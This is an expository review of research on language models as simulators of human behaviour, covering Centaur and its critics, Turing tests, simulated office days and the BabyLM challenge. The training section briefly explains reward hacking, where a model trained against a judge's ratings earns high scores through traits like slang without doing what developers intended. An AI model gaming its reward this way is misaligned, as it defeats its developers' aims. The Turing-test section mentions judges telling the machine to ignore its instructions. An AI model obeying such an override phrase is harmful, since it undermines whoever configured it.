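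Among larger models, the post-trained versions still beat their base models overall, which seems to contradict the results from Psych-201. But Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' probabilities directly, and asked the post-trained models to write out percentages because this gave much better results. A post-trained model might write that 30% of people would leave the train alone, yet divert it every time when it has to choose. SimBench therefore rewards knowledge about people, while Psych-201 tests how likely a model is to give the responses people gave.

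*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) also reads the probabilities directly for both kinds of model. It compares 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round, and the other player accepts or refuses. In another, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad.

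The base model's probabilities correlated more strongly with the human decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons. In bargaining, its typical advantage in correlation was 0.22 for the smallest models and 0.36 for the largest. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, or to be selfish or emotional, didn't remove this advantage.

In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted people's behaviour better than base models in 61 comparisons and worse in 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. Post-trained models also won 57 to 14 on one-round games and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training teaches models what people approve of, or what a textbook recommends, which predicts behaviour fairly well before the players have interacted. Later, people retaliate, return favours and stop trusting liars, and base models have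 learned more about this from human text.

Evidence from the one-round games supports this account. Human choices in those games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the game-theory solution in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions correlated with it at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28. One limitation is that the humans in the longer games were playing against language models, although they had not been told so for certain. The results also conflict less with Psych-201 than they first appear to, because most responses in a long experiment follow a series of earlier ones.

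### Passing for human in conversation

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had human judges exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. The judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, they chose it 36% of the time, even though it was still instructed to convince them that it was human.

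The test was easier than it sounds, because it mostly measured whether a model could chat briefly in a convincing style. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, won 23% of its games. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and most often cited the style of the messages as the reason for their verdicts. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a trick, such as telling the other side to ignore its instructions, but few did this.

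Results vary across other tests. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study in Finnish, reports that judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to expose the machine. With so few games, judges could still be somewhat better than chance. Speech seems harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified about 73% of spoken dialogues.

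Even when a model's text fools many people, it can still be distinguishable from human text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave language models pairs of dialogues and asked which one was between two humans. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 78% of pairs.

Imitating someone well enough to convince their friends is a stricter test of individual likeness. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of that author's messages. Friends and colleagues chose the system over another friend doing an impression in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real author over the system in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the second is compatible with friends recognising the author anywhere from less than half the time to about 80%. The paper also describes an earlier test in which imitations failed with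 people who knew the person but did much better with strangers.

### A simulated week at the office

A five-minute conversation gives a model little time to drift from human behaviour. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whole working days in *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*. They recorded a shared office for a week with 11 cameras and labelled what people were doing, such as using a computer, talking or eating. They then had language models simulate eight-hour days for the five people who had been there most.

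Descriptions of these people helped very little. Cheng and colleagues measured the distance between the simulated and real divisions of time, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.21 when the model had only a name and pronouns, and 0.24 when it had a description written by the person. Replacing the model's choice of activity with statistics from the recordings, such as how often lunch followed computer work, cut the distance to 0.01. This close match is not surprising, because the statistics came from the same days the researchers used for the comparison.

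The same simulations were less realistic in other ways. Real people changed activity about 27 times a day. The simulations driven by the statistics made about 38 more changes, while those driven by the language model alone made 11 to 15 fewer. Every method also made a person's days too similar, and using the statistics made this worse. On a measure of how much one person's days differed, real people averaged 0.097, compared with 0.018 for the simulations that relied only on the statistics to choose activities.

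Cheng and colleagues found smaller errors on all 13 measures of how activities were distributed when they pooled the five people before comparing them with the simulations. If one simulated person talks too much and another too little, the office average can still look right. We can't tell from five people in one office how common these problems are, but the tax example shows why they could easily occur elsewhere.

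### Shared, exaggerated and missing biases

Human-like behaviour should include human mistakes. Binz and colleagues cite earlier work in which early language models showed biases similar to people's, while later models with more post-training tended to answer more rationally. Peng and colleagues' digital twins showed neither the attraction effect, where people often like an option more when a clearly inferior version of it appears alongside, nor the compromise effect, where people tend to prefer a middle option to the extremes. The twins also made no errors on factual questions that the people sometimes got wrong. Park and colleagues found that their models were also too rational in economic games, and that two hours of interview data didn't reduce this.

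Models exaggerate other human tendencies. When Park and colleagues simulated published experiments using demographic details, the differences between experimental groups were larger than among the real participants. Adding interviews and surveys closed about 46% of this gap. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), cited by Binz and colleagues, report amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions. A test that checks only whether a bias is present would count these cases as successes, even though the model shows the bias more strongly than people do.

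Some of the models' leanings come from something other than the people they imitate. Compared with their human counterparts, the digital twins expressed more trust in other people, more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern that targeted advertising is intrusive. Peng and colleagues suggest that the training text, post-training or the developer's standing instructions could be responsible.

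### Whether the likeness extends to new situations

People tend to stay with an option that someone has selected for them in advance, and they don't need to have read about this default effect to show it. Peng and colleagues' twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but failed to reproduce it in one with a new design. This is probably because the models had learned from their training text how people behave in the classic experiment, and that knowledge didn't carry over to the new one.

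This is one result from one set of twins, but it shows why a match on well-known experiments is weak evidence of shared dispositions. A model could match people on a hundred familiar tasks because it shares their dispositions, or because it has learned what people did in each task. Its behaviour would differ between these two cases only when the situation changes.

A model that generalises well to new tasks may still match a population without resembling any one person in it. A base model copies a mixture of people, so it can contradict itself from one conversation to the next. On one account, post-training gives a model a more stable character by selecting one persona out of many, but the results from Psych-201 suggest that post-trained models predict what people do slightly less well than base models. The Turing tests also show how much a model's apparent humanity can depend on its instructions,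 since GPT-4.5 was the same network with and without the description of a shy young person.

In a better test, researchers would record the model's predictions for a new experiment before running it on people. They would also change something that ought to matter to a person, such as the size of a reward or whether anyone is watching, and check whether the model's behaviour changes about as much as people's does. To look for stable dispositions, they could give the same simulated person several unrelated tasks and check whether one who is cautious with money is also cautious in the other ways that real cautious people are.

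Cheng and colleagues make a similar point about their office. Their recordings show what people did but not why, so a simulation that matches every coffee break might still predict behaviour incorrectly if conditions changed. If the coffee machine moves, someone who goes to the kitchen at eleven for coffee will go elsewhere, but someone who goes there to meet a colleague may not. A model that has copied only the timing of the visits can't distinguish between these cases.

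## Training directly on records of human choices

A language model learns how people behave only as a by-product of predicting what they wrote. Researchers can also train a model directly on the choices people made. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) created Centaur this way in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

Psych-101 collects the records of 160 psychology experiments, rewritten as text. It covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, mostly in tasks on learning and decision-making. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, from the instructions to the last choice, as in the later Psych-201.

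In one experiment, participants had to work out a rule that sorts shapes into two categories, R and C. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, reproduce part of a session: "You see a big black square. You press C. The correct category is R." (In the data, double angle brackets mark the response.)

In ordinary pretraining, every token of this passage would count towards the loss. Binz and colleagues counted only the participant's response, the letter C. They therefore trained Centaur to predict the mistake, not the next shape or the right answer. This is behavioural cloning again, with the transcript so far as the situation and the key press as the action.

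Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion adjustable numbers, and left all of those numbers unchanged. Instead they trained an adapter, a small set of extra numbers attached to the network's layers. A layer multiplies its input X by a large table of numbers, W. With the adapter, its output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here L₁ and L₂ are the tables that training adjusts, and α sets how strongly they affect the output. L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, and L₂ expands them back to full size. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W has 64 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together have only 128,000. The whole adapter was 0.15% the size of Llama, and training it took about five days on one graphics chip. Longer training led to overfitting, meaning the model fitted its training records in ways that didn't carry over to new ones.

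### New people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with cognitive models, which are short sets of equations that psychologists write for one kind of task. In one such model, the estimated value of a slot machine might rise after each win and fall after each loss. They also tested all three on experiments not in Psych-101. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood, so lower scores are better.

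| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On familiar experiments, Centaur's score is equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

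The test with a new story used the two-step task. In the version Centaur had trained on, the participant picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but three times in ten it goes to the other one. The participant then picks one of two aliens, who may or may not have treasure. The new version has magic carpets instead of spaceships but works the same way. Centaur kept most of its lead.

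The three-option result makes Centaur look a little better than it should. The cognitive model scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 for giving each option equal odds, mainly because Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a two-option task and those settings didn't transfer.

Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data. Centaur still predicted people's answers there better than Llama did, but its score of 1.65 is equivalent to giving each answer people gave a probability of about 19%, roughly the same as guessing evenly among five options. Llama's score may also have been worse because it gave some probability to words that weren't possible answers, a problem that training on any set of transcripts could correct. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that Centaur had learned how people reason.

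In the later, broader Psych-201 study, Binz and colleagues found that Centaur improved on the base model by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10) on tasks it had not trained on, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Describing the participant in the prompt had made almost no difference. Although the two results come from different sets of tasks, they suggest that training on choices helps much more.

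Like the tests of Maia, all of these tests relied on people's real earlier choices, so they couldn't reveal compounding errors. Binz and colleagues therefore also let Centaur play whole sessions using its own choices. In a game with two slot machines, it earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, some people tend to repeat whatever was last rewarded, others plan using what they know about the spaceships, and others mix the two. Centaur's sessions included all three patterns, so it reproduced some of the variety that prompted digital twins had lacked.

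A model can earn the same average reward as people while making different choices. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, gave Centaur a game that makes such differences easier to detect. One machine gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap at trial 50. Predicting a real person's choices after the swap is fairly easy, because the transcript soon shows them changing machines. A model playing by itself has no human choices to follow, so it has to react to the missing rewards.

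### The shortcut objection

A model that is given a person's earlier choices can also score well just by predicting that the person will repeat them. Suppose someone repeats their previous choice 90% of the time. A model that uses only this habit, with no information about the options, gets an average score of 0.33, much better than the 0.69 for even odds. A good predictor should use such habits, but a model that relies on them too heavily may have learned little about how people respond to the task.

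Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that Centaur may predict a person's choices from their past choices rather than from the task. They tested it with prompts that separated the task information from the past choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on some tasks even without the task information, but did worse than them on others when the past choices were missing.

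Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one of them, participants see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches, and learn which kinds grow well in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding changed the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the trees, choices and points.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.
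- They removed everything except the choices.

Liu and Ding reasoned that if Centaur truly understood the tasks, it should be reduced to guessing when they removed the instructions or everything but the choices, and it should answer J every time when given the misleading instruction. But Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions and with the misleading one, though it beat unmodified Llama on only two. With only the choices, it beat the cognitive models on two tasks. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it always did best with the original transcript, so it was also sensitive to what they had removed.

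The test with only the choices is stronger evidence for the objection than the other two. Without the instructions, a person could still work out most of the garden game from the trees and points, and Liu and Ding acknowledge that Centaur might do the same. The misleading order tests obedience, but Centaur was trained to predict what participants do. If a transcript shows someone pressing other keys after being told always to press J, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring the order.

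Beating the cognitive models is also an imperfect measure. Each of them used the same settings for every participant, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the transcript. Its success when given little information about the task may partly reflect how much people differ from each other.

### Hiding what participants saw

Oh and Gobet tested the objection on more experiments, using smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Besides the full transcript and one without instructions, they created a masked version that kept the format but removed the content, so "a small white triangle" might become "a shape" and a number of points would become "some points". A fourth version kept only the past choices. The masked and choices-only versions still listed the permitted responses.

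They measured how much of a model's predictive success remained with

R = (ln k − loss on the altered transcript) / (ln k − loss on the full transcript)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from giving them all equal odds. R is 1 if the model predicts as well as before and 0 if it does no better than guessing. With two options, for example, a rise in loss from 0.40 to 0.45 gives an R of 0.83. The table shows the averages for eight models across 27 experiments.

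| Transcript | R |
|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Content masked | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

Masking what participants saw and the feedback they received caused 75.7% of the total fall. Removing the instructions caused 12.5%, and removing the format caused 11.7%. So Oh and Gobet agree with Liu and Ding that the instructions matter fairly little, but found that past choices alone are usually not enough. Past choices alone did work well on two of the tasks that Xie and Zhu examined.

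A model that had only lost information could still give every option equal odds, which would make R zero. The negative values therefore mean that the altered transcripts led the models to make confident wrong predictions, probably because the training data contained nothing similar. So some of the 75.7% may reflect this distribution shift as well as the loss of information that the models normally use. Oh and Gobet also ran these tests on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so Centaur itself might respond differently.

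Another of their tests shuffled the earlier trials without changing their content. In one experiment, 768 participants picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were unrelated, so their order shouldn't matter, and shuffling them barely changed the trained models' predictions. In another, 1,295 participants chose between rewards at different times. Each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, so the order should matter, and shuffling did change the predictions. If a model were just continuing a sequence of key presses, its predictions would probably have changed in both cases. The test covered only one experiment of each kind.

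Together, these results make the strongest version of the objection unlikely, at least for the smaller models, which seem to use both what participants saw and what they had done before. But in some tasks, past choices are so informative that a high score is weak evidence that a model has captured how people respond to anything else.

### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

A model can be much smaller than Centaur and still predict people's choices in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and a larger adapter than Centaur's matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. Across their eight main models, training on human choices improved the score by 0.188 on average. Increasing the size of the trained Qwen model from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters improved the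 score by only another 0.019.

Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. The same eight models scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on familiar experiments but between 0.788 and 1.033 on the new ones, and the largest model in each family did best. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, on familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones.

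Oh and Gobet's result is consistent with the improvement of d = 0.28 on new tasks, because that figure compares Centaur with its own base model, while they compared all their models, including very small ones, with a strong base model. Their result means that researchers studying a new kind of task may do better with a large base model than with a small one trained on human choices.

More data from the same experiments would probably not help much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants, their largest model improved by less, with gains falling from 0.016 to 0.008. They always included all 160 experiments, so they couldn't tell how much a wider variety of tasks would help. They suspect it would help more than adding participants, because the models are already close to a limit on familiar tasks but far from one on new tasks.

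### Prediction and explanation

Predicting a choice is different from explaining it. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They think a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and that these should rule out some behaviour. They praise the dataset and the scale of the collaboration, and Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also call the dataset valuable.

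For example, no serious theory of memory would allow people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur's design does, because the model could learn that pattern from invented data as easily as it learned the real one. A wrong prediction from Centaur also wouldn't refute any particular claim about the mind, because the fault could lie in the training data, the adapter or any of Llama's 70 billion numbers. This is why Orr and colleagues describe Centaur as not even wrong.

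They also point out that Centaur and the participants don't do quite the same task. In one experiment, people have to press a key as quickly as possible when they see one colour and do nothing when they see another. Centaur reads a transcript that records which colour appeared and how many milliseconds the person took to respond. If it predicts a response time, it does so by predicting the next tokens in the transcript, and how long that takes depends on the computer. Binz and colleagues had not given people the text version to see whether they behaved the same way.

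Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. Orr and colleagues reply that these predictions required a separate statistical model for every person and brain region. They think the match may show only that the brain and the network both carry information about the task.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human mechanisms from human-level performance. They list four features that theories of the two-step task attribute to people: adjusting expectations after each reward, planning with knowledge of the spaceships, remembering recent events, and being able to hold only a few items in memory. They credit Centaur only with remembering recent events, because its parameters stay fixed during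 a session, it has no explicit planning step, and it can consult the whole transcript.

The unlimited memory is a clear difference from people. The conclusions about learning and planning are less certain, because a network could do the equivalent of either in its activations without changing its parameters. Researchers would have to examine those activations to find out.

Da Pelo and colleagues also ran an experiment to show that a model could match Centaur without training on human choices. They gave a system that looked up information about the rewards in the two-step task to five ordinary models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 on the task, close to Centaur's published 0.51.

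This comparison is weaker than it looks, and Da Pelo and colleagues call it approximate. They couldn't read the models' probabilities directly, so they repeated each question 150 times and counted the answers. But they used a setting that should make a model give its most probable answer every time, so the counts may be a poor guide to its probabilities.

The models could also look up the current trial's reward, which a participant learns only after choosing. When the researchers removed it, Maverick's score worsened to 0.67 and GPT-5.1's to 0.69, almost the same as guessing. The experiment therefore doesn't show that prompting can replace training on human choices.

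The argument about mechanisms doesn't depend on this experiment, because many different processes can produce the same choices. Centaur's good predictions are evidence that its outputs are human-like, and its success on altered and new tasks is some evidence that its dispositions are too. Neither result shows that it reaches its choices as a person does.

A predictor can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the choices, and it suggested that people chose the product with more positive ratings and followed the most reliable expert when there was a tie.

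Written as a formula, this rule predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better, but Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule missed a predictable pattern in the choices. Binz and colleagues looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert.

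The researchers then replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new formula scored 71.7. The formula is a hypothesis about how people weigh advice, which psychologists can understand and test. The researchers used Centaur to find where the earlier explanation failed. Oh and Gobet recommend their smaller models for the same purpose, but only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

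### From the laboratory to everyday behaviour

Most choices in Psych-101 are key presses in artificial games. Oh and Gobet describe other projects that use records closer to ordinary life. Socrates is trained on large social science surveys that include details about the respondents, HumanLLM on social media, and Be.FM on the behavioural science literature.

These projects have also tried alternatives to plain cloning. According to Oh and Gobet, Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on contrasting pairs of answers, which predicted individuals' survey answers better than cloning did. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons in writing before it predicts a choice between gambles. They found that the written reasoning contributed to the model's accuracy.

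Conversations are harder to score than gambles because so many replies are possible that even an excellent model may give a person's actual reply a low probability. Developers can instead have another language model rate how human each reply seems and use that rating as the reward. But this can lead to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

For example, if a judge treated slang and spelling mistakes as signs of a human writer, training would favour them even when the model was imitating someone who writes formally. Human judges have a similar weakness, since those in the Turing tests relied heavily on the style of the messages. Scoring the probability the model gives to the person's actual reply avoids this problem, because the score doesn't depend on a judge's idea of what the person would write.

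Copying one particular person is harder still. Digital twins prompted with hundreds of a person's answers imitated that person only slightly better than twins given just demographic details. Training on a person's record could use more information than fits in a prompt, but the original Maia chess model needed thousands of a player's games to benefit from such training, and few people leave records of thousands of comparable decisions outside chess.

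Binz and colleagues hope that the personal details in Psych-201 will help future models capture differences between people. But neither Psych-201 nor Psych-101 follows the same person from one experiment to another. A model trained on them can learn how cautiously different people gamble, but not whether cautious gamblers are also slow to trust strangers. For this reason, Oh and Gobet want datasets in which the same participants complete several tasks.

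## What a child starts with and learns from

The people whose choices trained Centaur already had years of experience when they took part in the experiments. By college age, a person has encountered about 350 million words, according to *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026). *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1, the network Centaur was built from, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A child learns to talk from a small fraction of the words a student has heard and read, so the gap between a child and the network is even wider.

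### Words by the age of ten

Researchers estimate how much language children hear by recording families and counting the words. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) used transcripts from 42 children to estimate that adults typically say 1,537 words an hour to a child. At 12 waking hours a day, that makes about 561,000 words a month, or 6.7 million a year. The amount varies between families, and a child one standard deviation above the typical rate hears about 1.7 times as many words.

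Chang and Bergen (2021) use a lower estimate of 13,000 words a day in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, while *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses a higher one of 30,000.

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from 2024, on 18 trillion tokens. That is about 13.8 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word, the ratio *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes. The table compares this with the number of words a child has heard by the age of ten.

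| Estimate | Words a day | Words by age ten | Qwen2.5's words for each of the child's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Bergen | 13,000 | 47 million | 290,000 |
| Frank | 18,400 | 67 million | 210,000 |
| *Large Language Models as Proxies* | 30,000 | 110 million | 130,000 |

At Frank's rate, a child would need about two million years to hear as much language as Qwen2.5 was trained on. Some of a model's training text has no counterpart in a child's life. About a quarter of Llama 3's was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was computer code and 8% was in languages other than English. But if we count only the half that was general knowledge, Llama 3 was trained on about 90,000 words for each word a ten-year-old has heard.

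These ratios don't account for repetition. A model can train on the same page several times, with exactly the same tokens each time. A child may hear "put your shoes on" every morning for years, but the shoes, the weather and the parent's patience vary.

### What comes with the words

A toddler who hears "ball" can often see the ball and may be holding it, while a model that learns from text gets the word with only other words around it. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* therefore warns that comparing a model's tokens with a person's may mislead, and *Reading Without a Reader* treats the comparison only as a rough illustration. A ten-year-old has had about 44,000 waking hours of sight, sound and touch, and there is no agreed way to convert those into tokens.

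Children and language models also learn things in a different order. Babies look, listen and grasp for months before they say a word, and they talk for years before they read. Pretraining starts with finished adult prose, with the texts in shuffled order. When developers add pictures, they usually add them to a network that also learns from text, so, unlike a child, the network doesn't start learning from sight before it learns from text.

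Children also influence what they learn from. A baby who picks up a toy giraffe and turns it over sees it from many angles and knows that it is the same object. *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this kind of experience helps a network, using videos of people handling toys. Training the network to represent different views of one object similarly made it better at classifying images. So a network can get part of the benefit of play, but it can't choose its own views during pretraining. Somebody else had to turn the toys over and record which views belonged together.

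Adults also adjust their speech to children. Sentences averaged 4.5 tokens in the transcripts Chang and Bergen used, compared with 15.1 in the text that trained their models. *BabyLM Challenge* (2024), a paper on speech to children as training text, describes an experiment by Fernald in which four-month-olds preferred speech addressed to children over speech addressed to adults.

However, Frank notes that parents don't typically fine-tune their language to their child's level of development. In four sets of home recordings, he also found no clear change in the amount of adult speech per hour between 8 and 36 months of age, even though two-year-olds learn faster than one-year-olds.

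### Learning language from 100 million words

Since 2023, a yearly contest called the BabyLM challenge has tested how much language a model can learn from about as many words as a child hears. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, roughly a child's total by the early teens, or 10 million in a smaller division. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), who ran the first round, say in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that large models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more data than children and still do worse on many tests.

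The standard training text differs from what a toddler hears. About 29 million of its 100 million words are speech to children. The rest includes children's stories, film subtitles, adult conversations and 15 million words of Simple English Wikipedia.

In the 2024 round, models did better when they went through the text more times, which favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers also thought it implausible for a learner to get dozens or hundreds of repetitions of everything it has heard. Since 2025 they have therefore capped training at one billion words including repeats, or about ten passes through the text, and at 100 million words in the smaller division.

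*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) scored each model separately on language tasks and human-likeness. The language tasks included choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The human-likeness score measured how well the model matched data from people, such as how long readers spend on each word, when children learn particular words, and whether people prefer "veeded" or "vode" as the past tense of the invented verb "veed".

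| Model | Training words | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (winner in 2024, best version overall) | 100 million | 62.7 | 24.2 |
| Simple Diffusion | 100 million | 58.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way | 100 million | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| BLM, with a teacher | 100 million | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay | 10 million | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| MoEP | 10 million | 53.2 | 31.5 |

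No new entry in the 100-million-word division beat the previous year's winner. The most human-like model in the table learned from only 10 million words, and it ranked first largely because of its score on the ages at which children learn words. Another model trained on 10 million words did better on the language tasks but was the least human-like. In the other divisions, language scores and human-likeness tended to rise together, so this may be a quirk of a few small models, but it shows that a model can gain skill without becoming more like a person.

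How close the best models come to people depends on the test. Charpentier and colleagues report that some did about as well on the grammar pairs as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary training, one small model in *Reading Without a Reader* started at chance on the same test and reached 74% after about 300 billion tokens. A network can evidently learn much of English grammar from far less text than developers normally use.

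The models did much worse on tests that went beyond grammar. Their scores stayed under 60% on pairs that test common sense and knowledge of the world, where guessing would give 50%. They also did worse than people on GLUE, a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Askari and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words were well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by being irrelevant.

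They also couldn't reliably learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that networks develop the mechanism for this only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At Frank's rate, hearing 2.5 billion tokens would take nearly 300 years, yet a young child can learn a new game from one or two demonstrations.

Two divisions were meant to give models surroundings more like a child's. In one, models learned from pictures with captions. The only entry in 2025 averaged 19.9, compared with 31.1 for the better of the organisers' own models. In the other, a larger model acted as a teacher. The winning entry, BLM, wrote endings to stories, and the teacher graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. BLM did respectably but no better than models that learned only by reading.

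These results are weak evidence about children, because captioned photographs from the web differ from what a child sees, and grades for creativity differ from conversation with a parent. Charpentier and colleagues also suspect that the ready-made image data they provided limited the picture models' performance. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that both divisions would merge into the main ones, because few teams entered and none of their models did better than the alternatives.

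The 2026 round adds a division for English, Dutch and Chinese together, and its workshop is due in late October. A separate Chinese contest has already finished. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 18 teams entered and that the best score for language understanding was 61.0, on tests that differ from the English ones.

Wilcox (2025) and other organisers of the challenge conclude from the first round that a model can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of data, but that so far it doesn't do so in a psychologically plausible way. The result weakens the argument that a network can't learn grammar from what a child hears, but it doesn't show that children learn grammar in the same way.

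### Whether speech to children makes better training text

If children learn efficiently because of how adults speak to them, the same speech should help a model learn too. Early results were promising. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (2023) describes BabyBERTa, a model that Huebner and colleagues trained in 2021 on speech to children. BabyBERTa matched the grammatical knowledge of a standard model with less data, and it learned sentence structure better from speech to children than from Wikipedia.

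Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained two kinds of model on 29 million words of speech to children and, for comparison, on subtitles, Wikipedia, the BabyLM mixture and invented conversations resembling talk with children. Speech to children had no special value as training data. Ordering the conversations from younger children to older made no difference, but the order of sentences within a conversation did matter.

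The disagreement may be due to differences in what each team tested. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) compared training texts in French and English, and found that speech to children improved judgments of grammar when the model learned one language, while Wikipedia was consistently better for tasks about meaning. This seems plausible, because speech to children shows grammar clearly in short, repetitive sentences but covers fewer topics than Wikipedia.

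Other attempts to order the training text sensibly have also had disappointing results. Training on easy material before hard was the most popular approach in the 2025 BabyLM challenge, but the best entries gained their advantage by changing the network or its training task instead.

Feng and colleagues interpret their results as support for the view that children's advantage comes from a more efficient way of learning, not from better data. Their evidence rules out one version of the better-data explanation, that the words children hear account for the advantage. But their models were trained on transcripts, and a transcript of "look, a dog" contains neither the dog nor the pointing finger. The advantage could still come from data that the transcripts leave out.

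A network trained on this speech can also learn a different rule from it than children do. To turn "the dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had heard only simple sentences might instead conclude that the first "is" moves, which gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children very rarely make this error. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) trained networks on 8.5 million words of speech to children and found that they preferred questions formed by word order, as in this error.

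One explanation is that children are born expecting rules about sentence structure. Another is that they work the rules out from meaning, which the networks had no access to. The networks also learned from slightly fewer than 10 million words, while an American child has heard 10 to 33 million by the age of three, so more speech might have changed the outcome.

### Whether models learn in a child's order

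To compare the order in which children and models learn words, researchers need an age of acquisition for the model. Chang and Bergen track a word's surprisal, which is the model's loss on that word, during training. The surprisal falls along an S-shaped curve, and the curve's position shows when the model learned the word. Researchers can then check whether children also say early the words that models learn early.

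BabyLM now includes this comparison, but it needs careful interpretation. Chang and Bergen trained their models on mostly adult writing, so a model might learn "government" before "spoon" because of its training text, regardless of how it learns.

The BabyLM models' other skills developed unevenly. Their grammar scores rose steadily throughout training. Their past tenses for invented verbs started becoming more like people's only after the first 10 to 50 million words, counting repeats. Charpentier and colleagues wonder whether the models were at first memorising verbs, or applying a rule too widely, and then began to generalise properly. The models' scores for tracking which objects were in which box often started high, fell and rose again. These results don't show that the models follow a child's timetable, because children weren't put through the same sequence.

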